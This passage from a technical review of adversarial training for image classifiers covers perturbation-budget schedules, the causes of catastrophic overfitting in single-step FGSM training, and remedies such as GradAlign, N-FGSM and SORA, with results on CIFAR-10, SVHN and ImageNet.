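clipped between zero and the target. If ε_min is zero and ε_max is twice the target, the budget reaches the target halfway through the warm-up and stays there. A cosine version rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Unlike a curriculum of steps, warm-up makes the attack weaker by shrinking the ball, so PGD can still search it thoroughly.

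They also tested a periodic schedule, which resets both the learning rate and the budget after epochs 100 and 150 of 200. The trainer saves the network at the end of each period and combines the predictions of all three. This adds nothing to the training time but triples the computation needed to use the classifier. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size:

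| Budget schedule | Clean, one network | Robust, one network | Clean, three networks | Robust, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 81.38% | 43.40% | 79.00% | 49.02% |
| Cosine warm-up | 81.57% | 44.23% | 80.10% | 49.46% |
| Linear warm-up | 81.45% | 44.55% | 79.74% | 49.32% |

Resetting the learning rate and combining three networks raised robust accuracy by 5.6 points without a budget schedule. Warm-up added at most 0.4 points to that gain, and about one point to a single network. On VGG, an older architecture, warm-up left a single network's robustness almost unchanged but raised its clean accuracy by three to five points.

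Warm-up helped more on MNIST at a budget of 0.4, where accuracy under Square Attack rose from 80.42% to about 83%. It also let training succeed over a wider range of learning rates. This fits the theory, which predicts that training is hardest at large budgets.

### Starting with no attack

If early attacks matter little, training can skip them to save time. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, tested a fully trained robust network on adversarial examples built from its own weights at earlier epochs. The network classified the examples from the first epochs almost as well as clean images. They concluded that these examples had little influence on the final model, but the network could also have done well on them because it learned from them early in training.

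Their method, delayed adversarial training, tests the idea more directly. It trains on clean images until the training loss levels off, then switches to PGD-10. The loss counts as level when its value for one epoch is within a set percentage of its average over the preceding epochs. The switch has to come before the first learning rate cut, because a network that switched later adapted poorly to adversarial examples.

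For a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, training time fell from 14.7 hours to 7.8. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 48.5% to 49.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.9%. Given these times and the 2.2 hours that standard training took, the switch must have come at around epoch 85 of 155. With a schedule about half as long, training time fell 28%, from 9.5 hours to 6.8, and robust accuracy rose by almost two points.

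The time saving is easy to believe, since a clean epoch takes about a seventh as long as a PGD-10 epoch. The gain in robustness may come from reducing robust overfitting, the gradual fall in test robustness late in adversarial training, because a network that starts adversarial training later has less time to overfit. Gupta and colleagues also stopped some runs soon after the first learning-rate cut. On ResNet-18, stopping early raised the robustness of ordinary PGD training from 37.0% to 40.6%, about as much as delaying the attack did (40.4%). Doing both gave 41.1%. On ResNet-50, ordinary training with early stopping was slightly more robust than either delayed version. Only the wide network gained much from combining the two, reaching 53.6% compared with 49.2% for ordinary training stopped early.

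Those baselines are also weak. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD to 53.58% accuracy under PGD-10, more than 16 points above Gupta's figure. A schedule that improves a poorly tuned run may not improve a well-tuned one.

### Schedule or recipe?

The papers that proposed these schedules used very different training settings. According to Pang and colleagues, Cai's group trained for 300 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005, while Wang's trained for 120 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate ten times lower. In Pang and colleagues' own tests, a slight change in weight decay could shift robust accuracy by more than seven points. Every schedule described so far gained less than that, except the curriculum that depended on rounding. They also point to benchmarks in which stopping PGD training early matched almost all of the improvements that researchers had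 proposed. This weakens Cai's original diagnosis, because early stopping is a simpler way to address the fall in test accuracy that the curriculum was meant to fix.

Pang and colleagues tested budget warm-up on ResNet-18 by raising ε linearly from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 of 110 epochs, with everything else held constant. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.44%, 48.17% and 48.48%, compared with 48.51% without warm-up, and clean accuracy rose by less than 0.3 points. However, these warm-ups were short, while dynamic training strengthens its attack over most of the run.

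Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, tried a longer schedule. They trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labelled images, used another network to predict labels for the rest, and ran each setting three times. Raising the perturbation budget linearly over 60 epochs barely changed accuracy under AutoAttack (50.66% against 50.68%), which they attribute to the schedule's weaker training examples, but improved clean accuracy by 0.6 points. A schedule that rose past the target to 10/255 at epoch 70, then returned to 8/255, reached 50.85% under AutoAttack, a gain about as large as the variation between runs.

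*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) trains with an approximate version of PGD, controlled by a threshold that either stays constant or decays to zero. It reports accuracy comparable to standard PGD training with substantially less computation, but this result does not show extra robustness.

Architecture and starting point may matter more than these CIFAR-10 tests suggest. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that Ding and colleagues gained from a rising budget only at 24/255. They also report that Debenedetti and colleagues found that warm-up improved both clean and robust accuracy in vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier.

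Their experiments start from networks pretrained on clean images and adapt them to a new task with adversarial training. At a fixed budget of 4/255, a network could take 10 to 30 epochs to begin learning the task, and some never did. Their schedule raises the budget linearly from zero, then holds it at the target for the final epochs.

They compared the two approaches on six pretrained networks and five datasets. The schedule gave higher clean accuracy in all 30 combinations and higher robust accuracy at the target budget in 21. The largest gain was on car photographs, where the schedule raised one network's clean accuracy from 2.8% to 90.9% and its robust accuracy from 1.6% to 74.1%. Most of the nine losses in robust accuracy came where fixed-budget training already worked reasonably well. On photographs of dog breeds, for example, a Swin transformer gained 10.8 points of clean accuracy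 and lost 2.6 points of robust accuracy.

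## What catastrophic overfitting is and what causes it

A schedule that starts with a weak attack relies on that attack to keep finding damaging perturbations for as long as training uses it. In catastrophic overfitting, a single-step attack stops finding them partway through training. Researchers largely agree on what the collapse looks like but have proposed many explanations for it.

### One collapse in detail

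Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and tracked several quantities on the test set. For more than 20 epochs the training went well. The average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the single step found perturbations almost as damaging as a longer search did. Around epoch 23, three measurements changed together:

| Quantity | Before | After |
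|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment measures how close the loss is to linear around an image. It compares the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the image x with the same gradient at a random point x + η in the ball, and averages the cosine of the angle between them:

> average over (x, y) and η of cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ), with each entry of η uniform between −ε and ε

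When gradient alignment is 1, the gradient points the same way throughout the ball, and the corner FGSM picks is the worst point. When it is near zero, the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the gradient a short distance away.

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, and the drop in alignment means that many more of those signs differ between the two points. Roughly, if the gradient entries at the two points behave like correlated normal variables, about 90% of pixels have the same gradient sign at both points when the alignment is 0.95. At 0.05, only about 52% do, close to the 50% expected by chance. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell in the same way, so the two attacks no longer pointed in similar directions.

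Alignment is high at the start of training, and was 0.85 in the untrained ResNet-18. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also prove that a one-layer convolutional network with random weights, in the limit of many filters and image patches, has an alignment of at least 0.5 at any budget and close to 1 at small ones. Noise within a small budget is weak compared with the image, so it rarely changes which units of a random network are active. An explanation of catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training therefore has to account for why alignment later falls.

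Catastrophic overfitting also differs from robust overfitting in that robustness disappears on the training images as well as the test images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that test robustness still fell slightly during longer single-step training with a regularizer that prevented collapse, so preventing catastrophic overfitting doesn't prevent robust overfitting.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, defines catastrophic overfitting in a way that can be applied to any training log. PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images must drop by more than 30 points in one epoch and stay below 10% for the next three epochs, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%.

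### The budgets at which it happens

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked at budgets up to 6/255. A random start extended this to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Free training and PGD-2 lasted to larger budgets but also failed eventually. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10, averaged over five runs without early stopping:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
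|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Random-start FGSM | 45.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Free, m = 8 | 45.90% | 0.00% | 43.16% | 18.50% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% | 47.28% | 14.30% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% | 52.08% | 38.32% |

PGD-2's average of 9.92% has a standard deviation of 14 points, as we would expect if some of the five runs collapsed completely and others did not. In free training on SVHN, all five networks gave every image the same label, so their 18.50% is just the share of the most common class and does not indicate robustness.

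Collapse can therefore also occur with multi-step attacks. Step length may matter more than the number of steps. At 16/255, PGD-2 takes steps of 8/255, the length at which plain FGSM collapses on CIFAR-10, while PGD-10 takes steps of 3.2/255. But step length does not fully explain collapse, because free training takes steps as long as the full budget and did not collapse at 8/255.

The thresholds also depend on the data. On SVHN, the methods performed about equally well only up to 4/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM outlasted the random-start version, and its gradient alignment declined gradually at 2/255 and 4/255, with no sharp drop.

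### A filter that amplifies noise

To find out which part of a network causes the loss of linearity, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a much smaller network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 10/255. It had one convolutional layer with four 3 × 3 filters, followed by a layer that turned their outputs into class scores. Catastrophic overfitting occurred around epoch 6. As in the ResNet, PGD accuracy and gradient alignment fell together. The PGD loss grew about tenfold while the FGSM loss fell. Catastrophic overfitting therefore does not require a deep network or a very large number of parameters.

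The network had only four filters, so each one could be inspected. After the collapse, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that subtracts the surrounding pixels from the central one. Its weights, and the weights that carried its output to the next layer, grew much larger than those of the other filters. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse.

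A textbook version of the Laplace filter, which multiplies the central pixel by 4 and subtracts the four nearest neighbours, shows why the filter is so sensitive to noise. On a patch of uniform brightness it outputs zero. If random noise of up to 10/255 is added to each pixel, the output consists entirely of noise, with a root mean square of about 0.10. By comparison, a filter that averages nine pixels of brightness 0.5 outputs 0.5, and the same noise typically changes this by less than 0.01.

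The next step in the network turns this sensitivity into a change of gradient. Each output passes through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A position whose value is negative is inactive and contributes nothing to the gradient. On clean images, most of the Laplace filter's positions were inactive, but a little random noise activated nearly half of them. For a network with one filter and equal outgoing weights, gradient alignment has a simple form:

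> (positions active both with and without noise) / √( positions active without noise × positions active with noise )

Suppose 20 of 1,000 positions are active on the clean image and 500 are active after the noise. Even if all 20 stay active, the alignment is 20/√(20 × 500) = 0.2.

This experiment shows how a network's weights can make its loss surface highly non-linear. It is weaker evidence that the same thing happens in large networks, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible. It also doesn't explain why training would favour such a filter.

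### Training only at the edge of the budget

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-Step Adversarial Training*, attribute the problem to training only on perturbations of the maximum size and skipping the smaller ones in the same direction. A network can then classify an image correctly under the full perturbation while misclassifying it under a smaller one. They argue that this distorts the decision boundary and produces a highly curved loss surface. Their explanation fits the finding of Wong and colleagues that successful perturbations against a collapsed network tend to lie between the clean image and the edge of the ball.

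However, perturbations of the maximum size are not enough to cause a collapse, since PGD-10 training on corners alone worked as well as ordinary PGD-10. PGD computes gradients at points inside the ball on its way to the corner, so its later steps can change direction if the loss is high partway along. FGSM goes straight to the corner without computing gradients in between. Kim and colleagues' explanation therefore holds only when the perturbation is computed from a single gradient.

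Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which builds on papers from 2023 and 2024, describes how such a distortion could reinforce itself. Lin calls an adversarial example abnormal if it fails to mislead the network and so works against the inner maximization. *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* had already reported the extreme case, in which the perturbation lowers the loss. In Lin's account, training on abnormal examples distorts the decision boundary further, and a more distorted boundary produces more abnormal examples.

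Lin counted abnormal examples during random-start FGSM training at 16/255, which collapsed in the ninth epoch. The thesis reports that these examples are closely connected to the start of the collapse and that suppressing them prevents it. A self-reinforcing process would explain why the collapse is sudden, but something must make the abnormal examples start to multiply. Their presence alone does not trigger the collapse, since some already existed in the eighth epoch, when the network was still healthy.

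### Shortcuts and backdoors

Other explanations concern what the network learns. In a later chapter, Lin examined the loss surface of individual layers before, during and after a collapse, and tracked the singular values of each layer's filters, which measure how strongly a filter can amplify its input. Lin concludes that the network forms "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let it resist the training attack without learning genuine robustness. Changing the weights slightly during training disrupted these shortcuts and prevented collapse.

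Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare catastrophic overfitting with two ways of tampering with training data. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images so that the network assigns a chosen class to any image containing it but behaves normally on other images. With unlearnable examples, every training image carries a perturbation and keeps its correct label, so the network learns the perturbations and fails on clean images. Zhao and colleagues propose that FGSM perturbations act as weak triggers, and that the network learns to recognize the class from the perturbation through a pathway separate from the one that handles the image itself. This is close to label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues described in 2016.

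As their first piece of evidence, Zhao and colleagues compare the perturbations for different classes. With random-start FGSM at 16/255, the perturbations formed separate groups at epoch 5, but the groups overlapped completely by epoch 20, after the collapse. The researchers infer that a second pathway now dominates the gradient. The overlap fits poorly with the trigger explanation, because perturbations that carry class information should be easier to tell apart by class. Zhao and colleagues answer that the triggers make up only a small part of each perturbation.

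They also tested for triggers more directly. During training they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalized perturbations that came close to it. With the penalty, random-start FGSM training at 16/255 finished with 33.99% accuracy under PGD-10 and 14.76% under AutoAttack, compared with zero under both without it. The penalty also prevented collapse on CIFAR-100 and on a second architecture. But a comparison with PGD training is evidence against triggers. Perturbations for images of the same class resembled each other less under FGSM than under PGD, although the network's predictions on them were more uniform. A trigger shared by the whole class should make the FGSM perturbations more alike.

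The weights provide better support for a link with tampered data. Collapsed networks had some weights far from the average size in their layer. Penalizing these outliers kept random-start FGSM at 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, while an ordinary penalty on the size of all weights did not stop the collapse. Zhao and colleagues then applied the outlier penalty to standard training on unlearnable images. When the training images had perturbations of 4/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 17.50% to 86.71%. At 8/255, accuracy rose only from 9.85% to 46.57%.

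The same intervention therefore helped with both problems when perturbations were small. This is evidence that both involve unusually large weights, but it doesn't show that the perturbations in a collapsed network carry a class trigger.

Zhao and colleagues also trained collapsed networks on clean images for one epoch. This often restored stable adversarial training, although they warn that collapse tends to come back. The result is consistent with Li and colleagues' view that a collapsed network is still close to a robust one.

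### Features that classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, look at features that several classes have in common, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They measure a network's use of these features in four steps:

1. Attack each test image, and record how much every feature in the last layer contributes to the score of the correct class.
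2. Average these contributions over all the images in a class.
3. Compute the cosine between the averages for every pair of classes.
4. Add up the positive cosines.

With ten classes, the highest possible score is 90. During PGD training on CIFAR-10, the score was 25.6 when the network was most robust. By the end, the score had fallen to 9.0 and robust accuracy from 47.8% to 42.5%. In single-step training, the score was 2.1 after the collapse, and robust accuracy was near zero. Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting shared features is an underlying mechanism of both robust and catastrophic overfitting.

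The result is a correlation, and the collapse may cause the low score rather than the reverse. Wei and colleagues calculate the score on attacked images. A collapsed network misclassifies almost all of these, so its features would look disordered on them whatever caused the collapse. They also found much lower scores in networks with standard training, which have almost no robustness, so a low score may simply be typical of networks that are not robust.

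Their explanation for the forgetting is also better suited to a gradual decline. A feature shared between classes raises the scores of the wrong classes as well as the right one, so once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on such features. This gives no reason to expect a sudden loss within one epoch.

### The collapse batch by batch

Most studies measure robustness once per epoch, too rarely to show the order of events within a collapse. In a single-author preprint, Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. The training recipe is from *FastAT Benchmark*, which Pan co-wrote. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds.

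At each checkpoint Pan saved two sets of weights. One was the current set, and the other was a running average, into which each batch blends 0.05% of the current weights. The table compares the last healthy checkpoint with the next one, 100 batches later:

| Current weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

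The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout. This is partly because the latest 100 batches make up only about 5% of the average, so later results are more informative. In 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs that the benchmark had released, the averaged network collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current network in four runs and never collapsed in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, it eventually collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could analyse.

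A repeat run with checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the fall in robustness took only about 75 batches. In the 200 to 300 batches before that, the cosine between the training attack and PGD had already declined from 0.79 to 0.32, while accuracy under PGD-10 held up. Measurements taken once per epoch did not show this early decline, and statistical warning signs in the epoch-level curves appeared before only three of the 11 collapses.

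During the collapse, accuracy under PGD-3, with steps of 2/255, rose to 86% while PGD-10 defeated the network. Anyone who monitored training with the three-step attack would have concluded that robustness was improving.

Pan also followed 1,000 held-out images through the collapse. About 16% of those that the network had classified robustly became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the typical image did. These tended to be images where the correct class had only a small lead over the others. Images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second, independently trained network (rank correlation 0.48). The sudden fall in average robustness is therefore the last and fastest part of a process that starts with the images the network is least certain about.

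The changes in the weights were spread widely through the network. When Pan restored the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most to their healthy values, accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. In the four-filter network, by contrast, removing one filter restored most of the lost linearity. Such widespread changes may explain why Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find responsible filters in deep networks.

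### Causes and symptoms

In Pan's measurements, the training attack and PGD diverged for a few hundred batches before accuracy under PGD fell, which suggests that the training attack stops working before robustness disappears. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the agreement between the two attacks closely tracks gradient alignment, a measure of local linearity. The loss of local linearity is therefore a plausible cause of the lost robustness.

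The other changes look like consequences. Once the single step stops producing damaging perturbations, the network is in effect training on clean images, so its clean accuracy rises. Its accuracy under FGSM rises because FGSM no longer does much harm. The loss of shared features is probably a consequence too, since it accompanies a lack of robustness even in networks that were never adversarially trained.

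Several of the explanations are compatible and describe the same failure at different levels. An unusually large filter can amplify noise, which makes the gradient change over short distances. FGSM then follows a gradient that is valid only close to the image, so it may land on a harmless corner and produce an abnormal example. If the loss is high between the image and that corner, the decision boundary is distorted as Kim and colleagues describe. Lin's shortcuts and the weight outliers found by Zhao and colleagues would be the parts of the network that create this curvature. The backdoor explanation adds the claim that perturbations reveal the class, which the other steps do not depend on.

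Much of the evidence for these causes comes from adding a penalty on the suspected cause and finding that the network no longer collapses. But penalties on quite different things all prevent collapse. At 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented it with three separate penalties on the input gradient, one of which only limits its length. If collapse requires several conditions, removing any one of them will prevent it. A successful penalty therefore shows that a condition contributes to collapse, but not that it comes first.

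### Does the training loss push the network into collapse?

The remaining disagreement is about why the weights change. If the collapsed state is the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described, gradient descent moves towards it because that reduces the training loss. The four-filter network fits this explanation, since its FGSM loss fell as it collapsed.

Pan argues instead that the training loss barely changes, so nothing pushes the network into collapse and nothing pulls it back. To test this, Pan took 12 checkpoints around the collapse and moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w:

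> w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α running from 0 to 1

At each point Pan recomputed the training attack and measured the training loss and accuracy under PGD-10. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along all 12 paths, and it was no lower at the collapsed end. Along the six paths from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from roughly 45% to between 10% and 14%, a relative drop of 69–77%. Most of the fall came after α reached about 0.6.

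Pan concludes that the network drifts into collapse through random changes in its weights. Where the loss is flat along the path to collapse, its gradient has no component in that direction, so training does not correct movement along the path. Random variation between batches can then move the weights far along it. Averaging the weights would cancel much of this movement, which would explain why the averaged network stays robust for longer.

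There are three reasons to doubt that the loss is as flat as this suggests:

- **The loss has a narrow range.** The recipe uses strong label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability of only about 0.6. With ten classes, the smoothed loss cannot fall below roughly 1.5, and uniform guessing scores 2.3. If Pan's figures include the smoothing, a change of 7.5% at a loss of 2.0 is almost a fifth of the possible range.
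- **The path starts from the averaged weights.** Averaged weights often have a lower loss than the current ones. The current weights could therefore have improved during the collapse and still look no better than the average.
- **The argument about averaging is incomplete.** Pan assumes that random movement grows over time while its running average shrinks. In a simple random walk, the squared distance of the running average also grows, at about a third of the rate. Averaging delays the drift, but it does not remove it.

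Pan's own results also limit the explanation. It assumes that the drift has no consistent direction, but Pan states that this fails for plain FGSM training, the method Pan used to study the collapse. There, the average gradually follows the current weights into collapse. Resetting the network to its average left at most about 38% accuracy under AutoAttack. We would expect a consistent direction if the training loss were pushing the weights.

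Undirected drift is more plausible for the other method in the preprint, which adds terms that keep the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. Without resets, that method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs, and resetting the weights to their average prevented the collapse. The two accounts may therefore apply to different training methods. A more direct test would measure the FGSM loss without label smoothing at successive checkpoints of the current weights. If that loss falls steadily before robustness drops, the training loss is helping to cause the collapse.

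## Whether single-step training can be made stable

Several remedies prevent collapse in experiments, though researchers still dispute its cause. The simplest is to stop training before the network collapses. The others change the training loss, the attack or the weights.

### Stopping before the collapse

Early stopping needs a test that can detect a collapse, such as the 5-step PGD check that Wong and colleagues ran on one batch per epoch. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 390 weight updates, each with two forward and two backward passes, so the test adds less than 1% to the computation.

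Early stopping preserves some robustness in random-start FGSM training. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% accuracy under PGD-50-10 with early stopping and zero without it. Training with PGD-10 reached 30.65%.

Stopping early also lowers clean accuracy. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, it left the zero-start network 11 points below the PGD-7 one. The learning-rate schedule probably explains much of this drop. Networks usually gain much of their accuracy in the last epochs, when the learning rate falls towards zero, and a run that stops at the collapse never reaches those epochs.

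A PGD-10 test can also miss a collapse. Pan describes a collapsed network that kept 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. Choosing the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 score would have selected this network.

### Penalizing a curved loss surface

FGSM works when the loss is close to linear around each image, so a direct remedy is to train the network to stay that way. GradAlign, the regularizer that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

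> L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ·[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here δ is the FGSM perturbation, η is a random point in the ball, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracketed term is one minus the gradient alignment.

Suppose the gradient at the image is (1, 2, 2). If the gradient at the random point is (2, 1, 2), the cosine between them is 8/9 and the penalty, one minus the cosine, is about 0.11. If the gradient at the random point is (2, −2, 1) instead, the cosine is zero and the penalty is 1. Doubling the length of either gradient doesn't change the penalty, so the network can't lower it just by shrinking its gradients.

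The penalty contains a gradient, so updating the weights requires differentiating that gradient. This double backpropagation makes training take about three times as long as FGSM training. That is about as much computation as PGD-5 training, counted in forward and backward passes.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at any budget they tried:

| Budget | GradAlign, clean | GradAlign, PGD-50-10 | PGD-10 training, clean | PGD-10 training, PGD-50-10 |
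|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 81.00% | 47.58% | 81.88% | 50.04% |
| 16/255 | 58.46% | 28.88% | 60.28% | 33.24% |
| 24/255 | 41.80% | 17.07% | – | – |
| 32/255 | 23.07% | 12.93% | – | – |

The last row shows little more than the absence of collapse, since random guessing would give 10%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion call it a sanity check of no practical interest. They also varied training length at 8/255 and report no collapse "up to 200 epochs", although the longest run in that experiment lasted 250.

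GradAlign is most useful at large perturbation budgets. At 8/255, PGD-2 training reached 48.43% robust accuracy, slightly more than GradAlign, with about half the computation. At 16/255, PGD-2 alone averaged 9.92%, and adding GradAlign raised the average to 29.80%. On ImageNet, where plain FGSM did not collapse in the reported runs, GradAlign changed robust accuracy by less than one point at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255.

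Other penalties on the gradient worked about as well at 8/255 but not at 16/255, where a penalty on the gradient's length gave a robust accuracy of 13.64%. The standard deviation was 11 points, so some runs probably collapsed. A curvature penalty, which measures how much the gradient changes between the image and the FGSM point, reached 25.38%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute GradAlign's advantage to the fact that it uses only the directions of the gradients.

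The strength λ needs tuning. On CIFAR-10 they used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255, and on SVHN 2.5 and 4.0. They chose these values on the test sets and interpolated the rest. At 16/255, any λ from 0.25 to 4 came close to the best result, and smaller values allowed collapse. That wide range does not carry over to every network. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues had to raise λ to prevent collapse in a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-100. On SVHN at 6/255 and above, they found no competitive setting for that network, and some or all runs ended close to giving every image the same label.

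### Cheaper penalties

A trainer can test whether the loss is linear using only forward passes, without differentiating a gradient. If the loss is linear along a line segment, its value at the midpoint equals the average of its values at the two ends, so any gap between them is a sign of curvature. ELLE, a regularizer that Abad Rocamora and colleagues published in 2024, penalizes gaps of this kind.

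The evidence on ELLE is mixed. *SORA* reports that ELLE stayed robust on medical images where several other methods failed, though it used substantially more time or memory than the fastest methods. In the benchmark results that Pan reproduces, ELLE averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give these figures. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the standard deviation was only 0.21 points.

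Lin and colleagues penalize abnormal adversarial examples, whose perturbations fail to mislead the network. Combined with strong noise, this penalty gave 47.38% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in the same benchmark, with little variation. On Tiny-ImageNet the average was 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65, so the penalty did not make training reliable there.

### Adding more noise

De Jorge and colleagues kept the training loss and changed the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, treats noise as data augmentation, a random change to the image made before the attack begins:

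1. Draw a noise value η for each pixel uniformly between −k and k, where k = 2ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + η.
3. Add ε · sign(gradient) to x + η.
4. Update the weights on the result without clipping it back into the budget.

The method takes the same number of passes as FGSM. With k = ε, it would be identical to Schwinn and colleagues' unclipped method, so the main change is doubling the noise.

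Omitting the clipping step matters more as the noise grows. If a pixel's noise value is 2ε, the gradient step moves it to 3ε or to ε. Clipping would set it to ε in both cases, so the gradient would have no effect on that pixel. De Jorge and colleagues found that clipping shortened the part of the perturbation that came from the gradient and lowered robust accuracy.

Without clipping, a pixel with a positive gradient changes by between −ε and 3ε, and half of such pixels exceed the budget. The root-mean-square change is about 1.53ε, compared with 0.89ε for random-start FGSM. This is further evidence that noise does more than shorten the perturbation.

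De Jorge and colleagues tested whether the benefit of N-FGSM came from its longer perturbations. Lengthening the FGSM step without adding noise led to collapse. With noise of k = ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but a step of 1.5ε gave zero, so a longer step needs more noise. They suggest that strong noise smooths the loss surface, and the surface they plotted after N-FGSM training looked much like the one after GradAlign training.

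Adding noise lowers clean accuracy only slightly because random directions raise the loss far less than the FGSM direction does. By contrast, when de Jorge and colleagues trained with GradAlign on a larger perturbation budget and tested at 8/255, the best robust accuracy rose from 48.14% to 50.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.29%.

N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign's robustness with about a third of the computation. In runs with three seeds at each perturbation budget, it avoided collapse up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN. PGD-10 training was more robust, and the gap widened as the budget grew. A longer training schedule caused robust overfitting but no collapse. On ImageNet at 6/255, N-FGSM reached 17.12% accuracy under PGD-50-10.

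These results required some changes to the default settings. The ResNet-18 needed k = 3ε on SVHN at 12/255. The wide network needed k = 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and a shorter attack step on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255. The defaults therefore failed or did poorly at the largest budgets, where stability is hardest to achieve.

### Starting from earlier perturbations

Random noise gives the attack a varied starting point but not an especially good one. Prior-guided methods instead start from perturbations computed earlier in training, which tends to make the single step stronger. According to Pan, the best-known version, FGSM-PGI, also penalizes the distance between the network's outputs at that starting point and on the new adversarial example.

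The attack still takes one gradient step, but the trainer may have to store old perturbations. At four bytes per value, storing one perturbation per training image would take about 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10 and roughly 770 GB for ImageNet at the usual resolution.

In the benchmark that Pan draws on, FGSM-PGI reached 49.89% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.08. This small spread is only weak evidence of stability, because the protocol keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, which may come from before a collapse. Plain FGSM scored 37.28% with a standard deviation of 0.30 under the same protocol, yet it collapsed on all three seeds when Pan retrained it.

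### Adapting the size of the step

A single-step attack can also fail because its step is the wrong size. *SORA* tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting and attributes it to training with perturbations of one fixed, large size.

Kim and colleagues had already tried to prevent collapse by dividing the FGSM step into equal parts, running the network at each point along the way, and training on the perturbation that gives the lowest accuracy. This needs several extra forward passes, and de Jorge and colleagues found that it did not work in every setting.

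SORA, the method that the paper introduces, estimates a good step length from gradients that training computes anyway. Write p for the sign of the gradient g at the attack's starting point, and g′ for the gradient at the attacked image. The loss initially rises along p at a rate of ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute gradient entries. At the end of the step, its slope along p is p·g′. If the loss is quadratic along this line, the slope changes steadily and the loss peaks where it reaches zero:

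> α* = α / (1 − r), where r = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

For example, if a step of 8/255 reduces the slope to 60% of its initial value, the peak is at 20/255. If the step reverses the slope completely, so that r = −1, the peak is at 4/255, halfway along the step. When r is 1 or more, the slope has not decreased, so the method takes the longest allowed step.

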